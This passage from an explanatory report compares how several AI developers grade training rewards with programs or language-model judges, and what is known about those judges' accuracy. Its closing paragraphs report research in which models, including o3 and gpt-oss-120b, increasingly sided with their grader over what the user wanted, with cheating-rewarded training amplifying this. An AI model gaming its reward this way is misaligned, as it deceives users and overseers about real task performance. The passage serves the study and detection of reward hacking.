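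### What the pattern supports

| Report | Graded by programs | Graded by a judge | Judge and what it sees | Use of human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Logic, code, explicit instructions | Maths and science; open-ended requests; research reports | gpt-oss-120b with the correct answer; StepFun's own judge with a reference response; a judge with a rubric | Experts' preferences led to a simpler rubric scale |
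| *DeepSeek-V4* | Tasks that are easy to check | Tasks that are hard to check | The policy itself, with a rubric | A small set of annotations helped train the judge |
| *Qwen3 Technical Report* | Format, explicit instructions, reasoning tasks | General requests with a reference answer | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct with the reference | Preferences trained a separate scoring model |
| *MiniMax-M1* | Explicit constraints in instructions | Questions that rules grade badly; open-ended requests | MiniMax's own judge with a correct or reference answer | People graded a benchmark for the judge |

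StepFun, Alibaba and MiniMax showed their judges a reference for at least some tasks. Tests of reference-free judges, such as Fu and Liu's test in 25 languages, may therefore overstate the errors in those parts of training. The studies of law exams and long documents are closer to this practice because the judge also had a reference. For research reports at StepFun and hard-to-check tasks at DeepSeek, the judge's reliability depends largely on how precisely the rubric describes a good answer. A rubric that lists the expected facts helps the judge nearly as much as a reference does, but if the rubric only asks for "cultural accuracy", the judge must rely on its own knowledge.

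The descriptions of the reward systems for Step 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 contain no agreement rates between judges and people, either overall or by language. StepFun and DeepSeek may have measured agreement without publishing the results, but readers can't tell from these descriptions whether the judges were as accurate in Thai as in Chinese. Ramos and colleagues did publish error rates for their long-document judge, though not by language.

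All four developers are Chinese, and Chinese and English have unusually large amounts of training text. Developers of models for Indian or African languages may use judges differently, or may have better access to native speakers who can check the judges.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

In published research, Anthropic has trained models on judges' verdicts for harmful content, in *Constitutional AI*, and Google DeepMind has done so for maths, in its experiments with a critic. These papers describe methods and experiments, so they don't establish which rewards the companies used to train the models they sell today. The evidence for OpenAI is less direct. Its o3 model increasingly sided with its grader during training, but Højmark and colleagues do not attribute this to language-model judges.

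Højmark and colleagues suggest that developers could use their test as an early warning of reward hacking. When the grader rewarded something other than what the user wanted, training that rewarded cheating raised the shift toward the grader from 29 to 83 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 0 to 7 points in Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The absolute levels are hard to compare between the two models. They have yet to confirm that the test can detect reward hacking during training.
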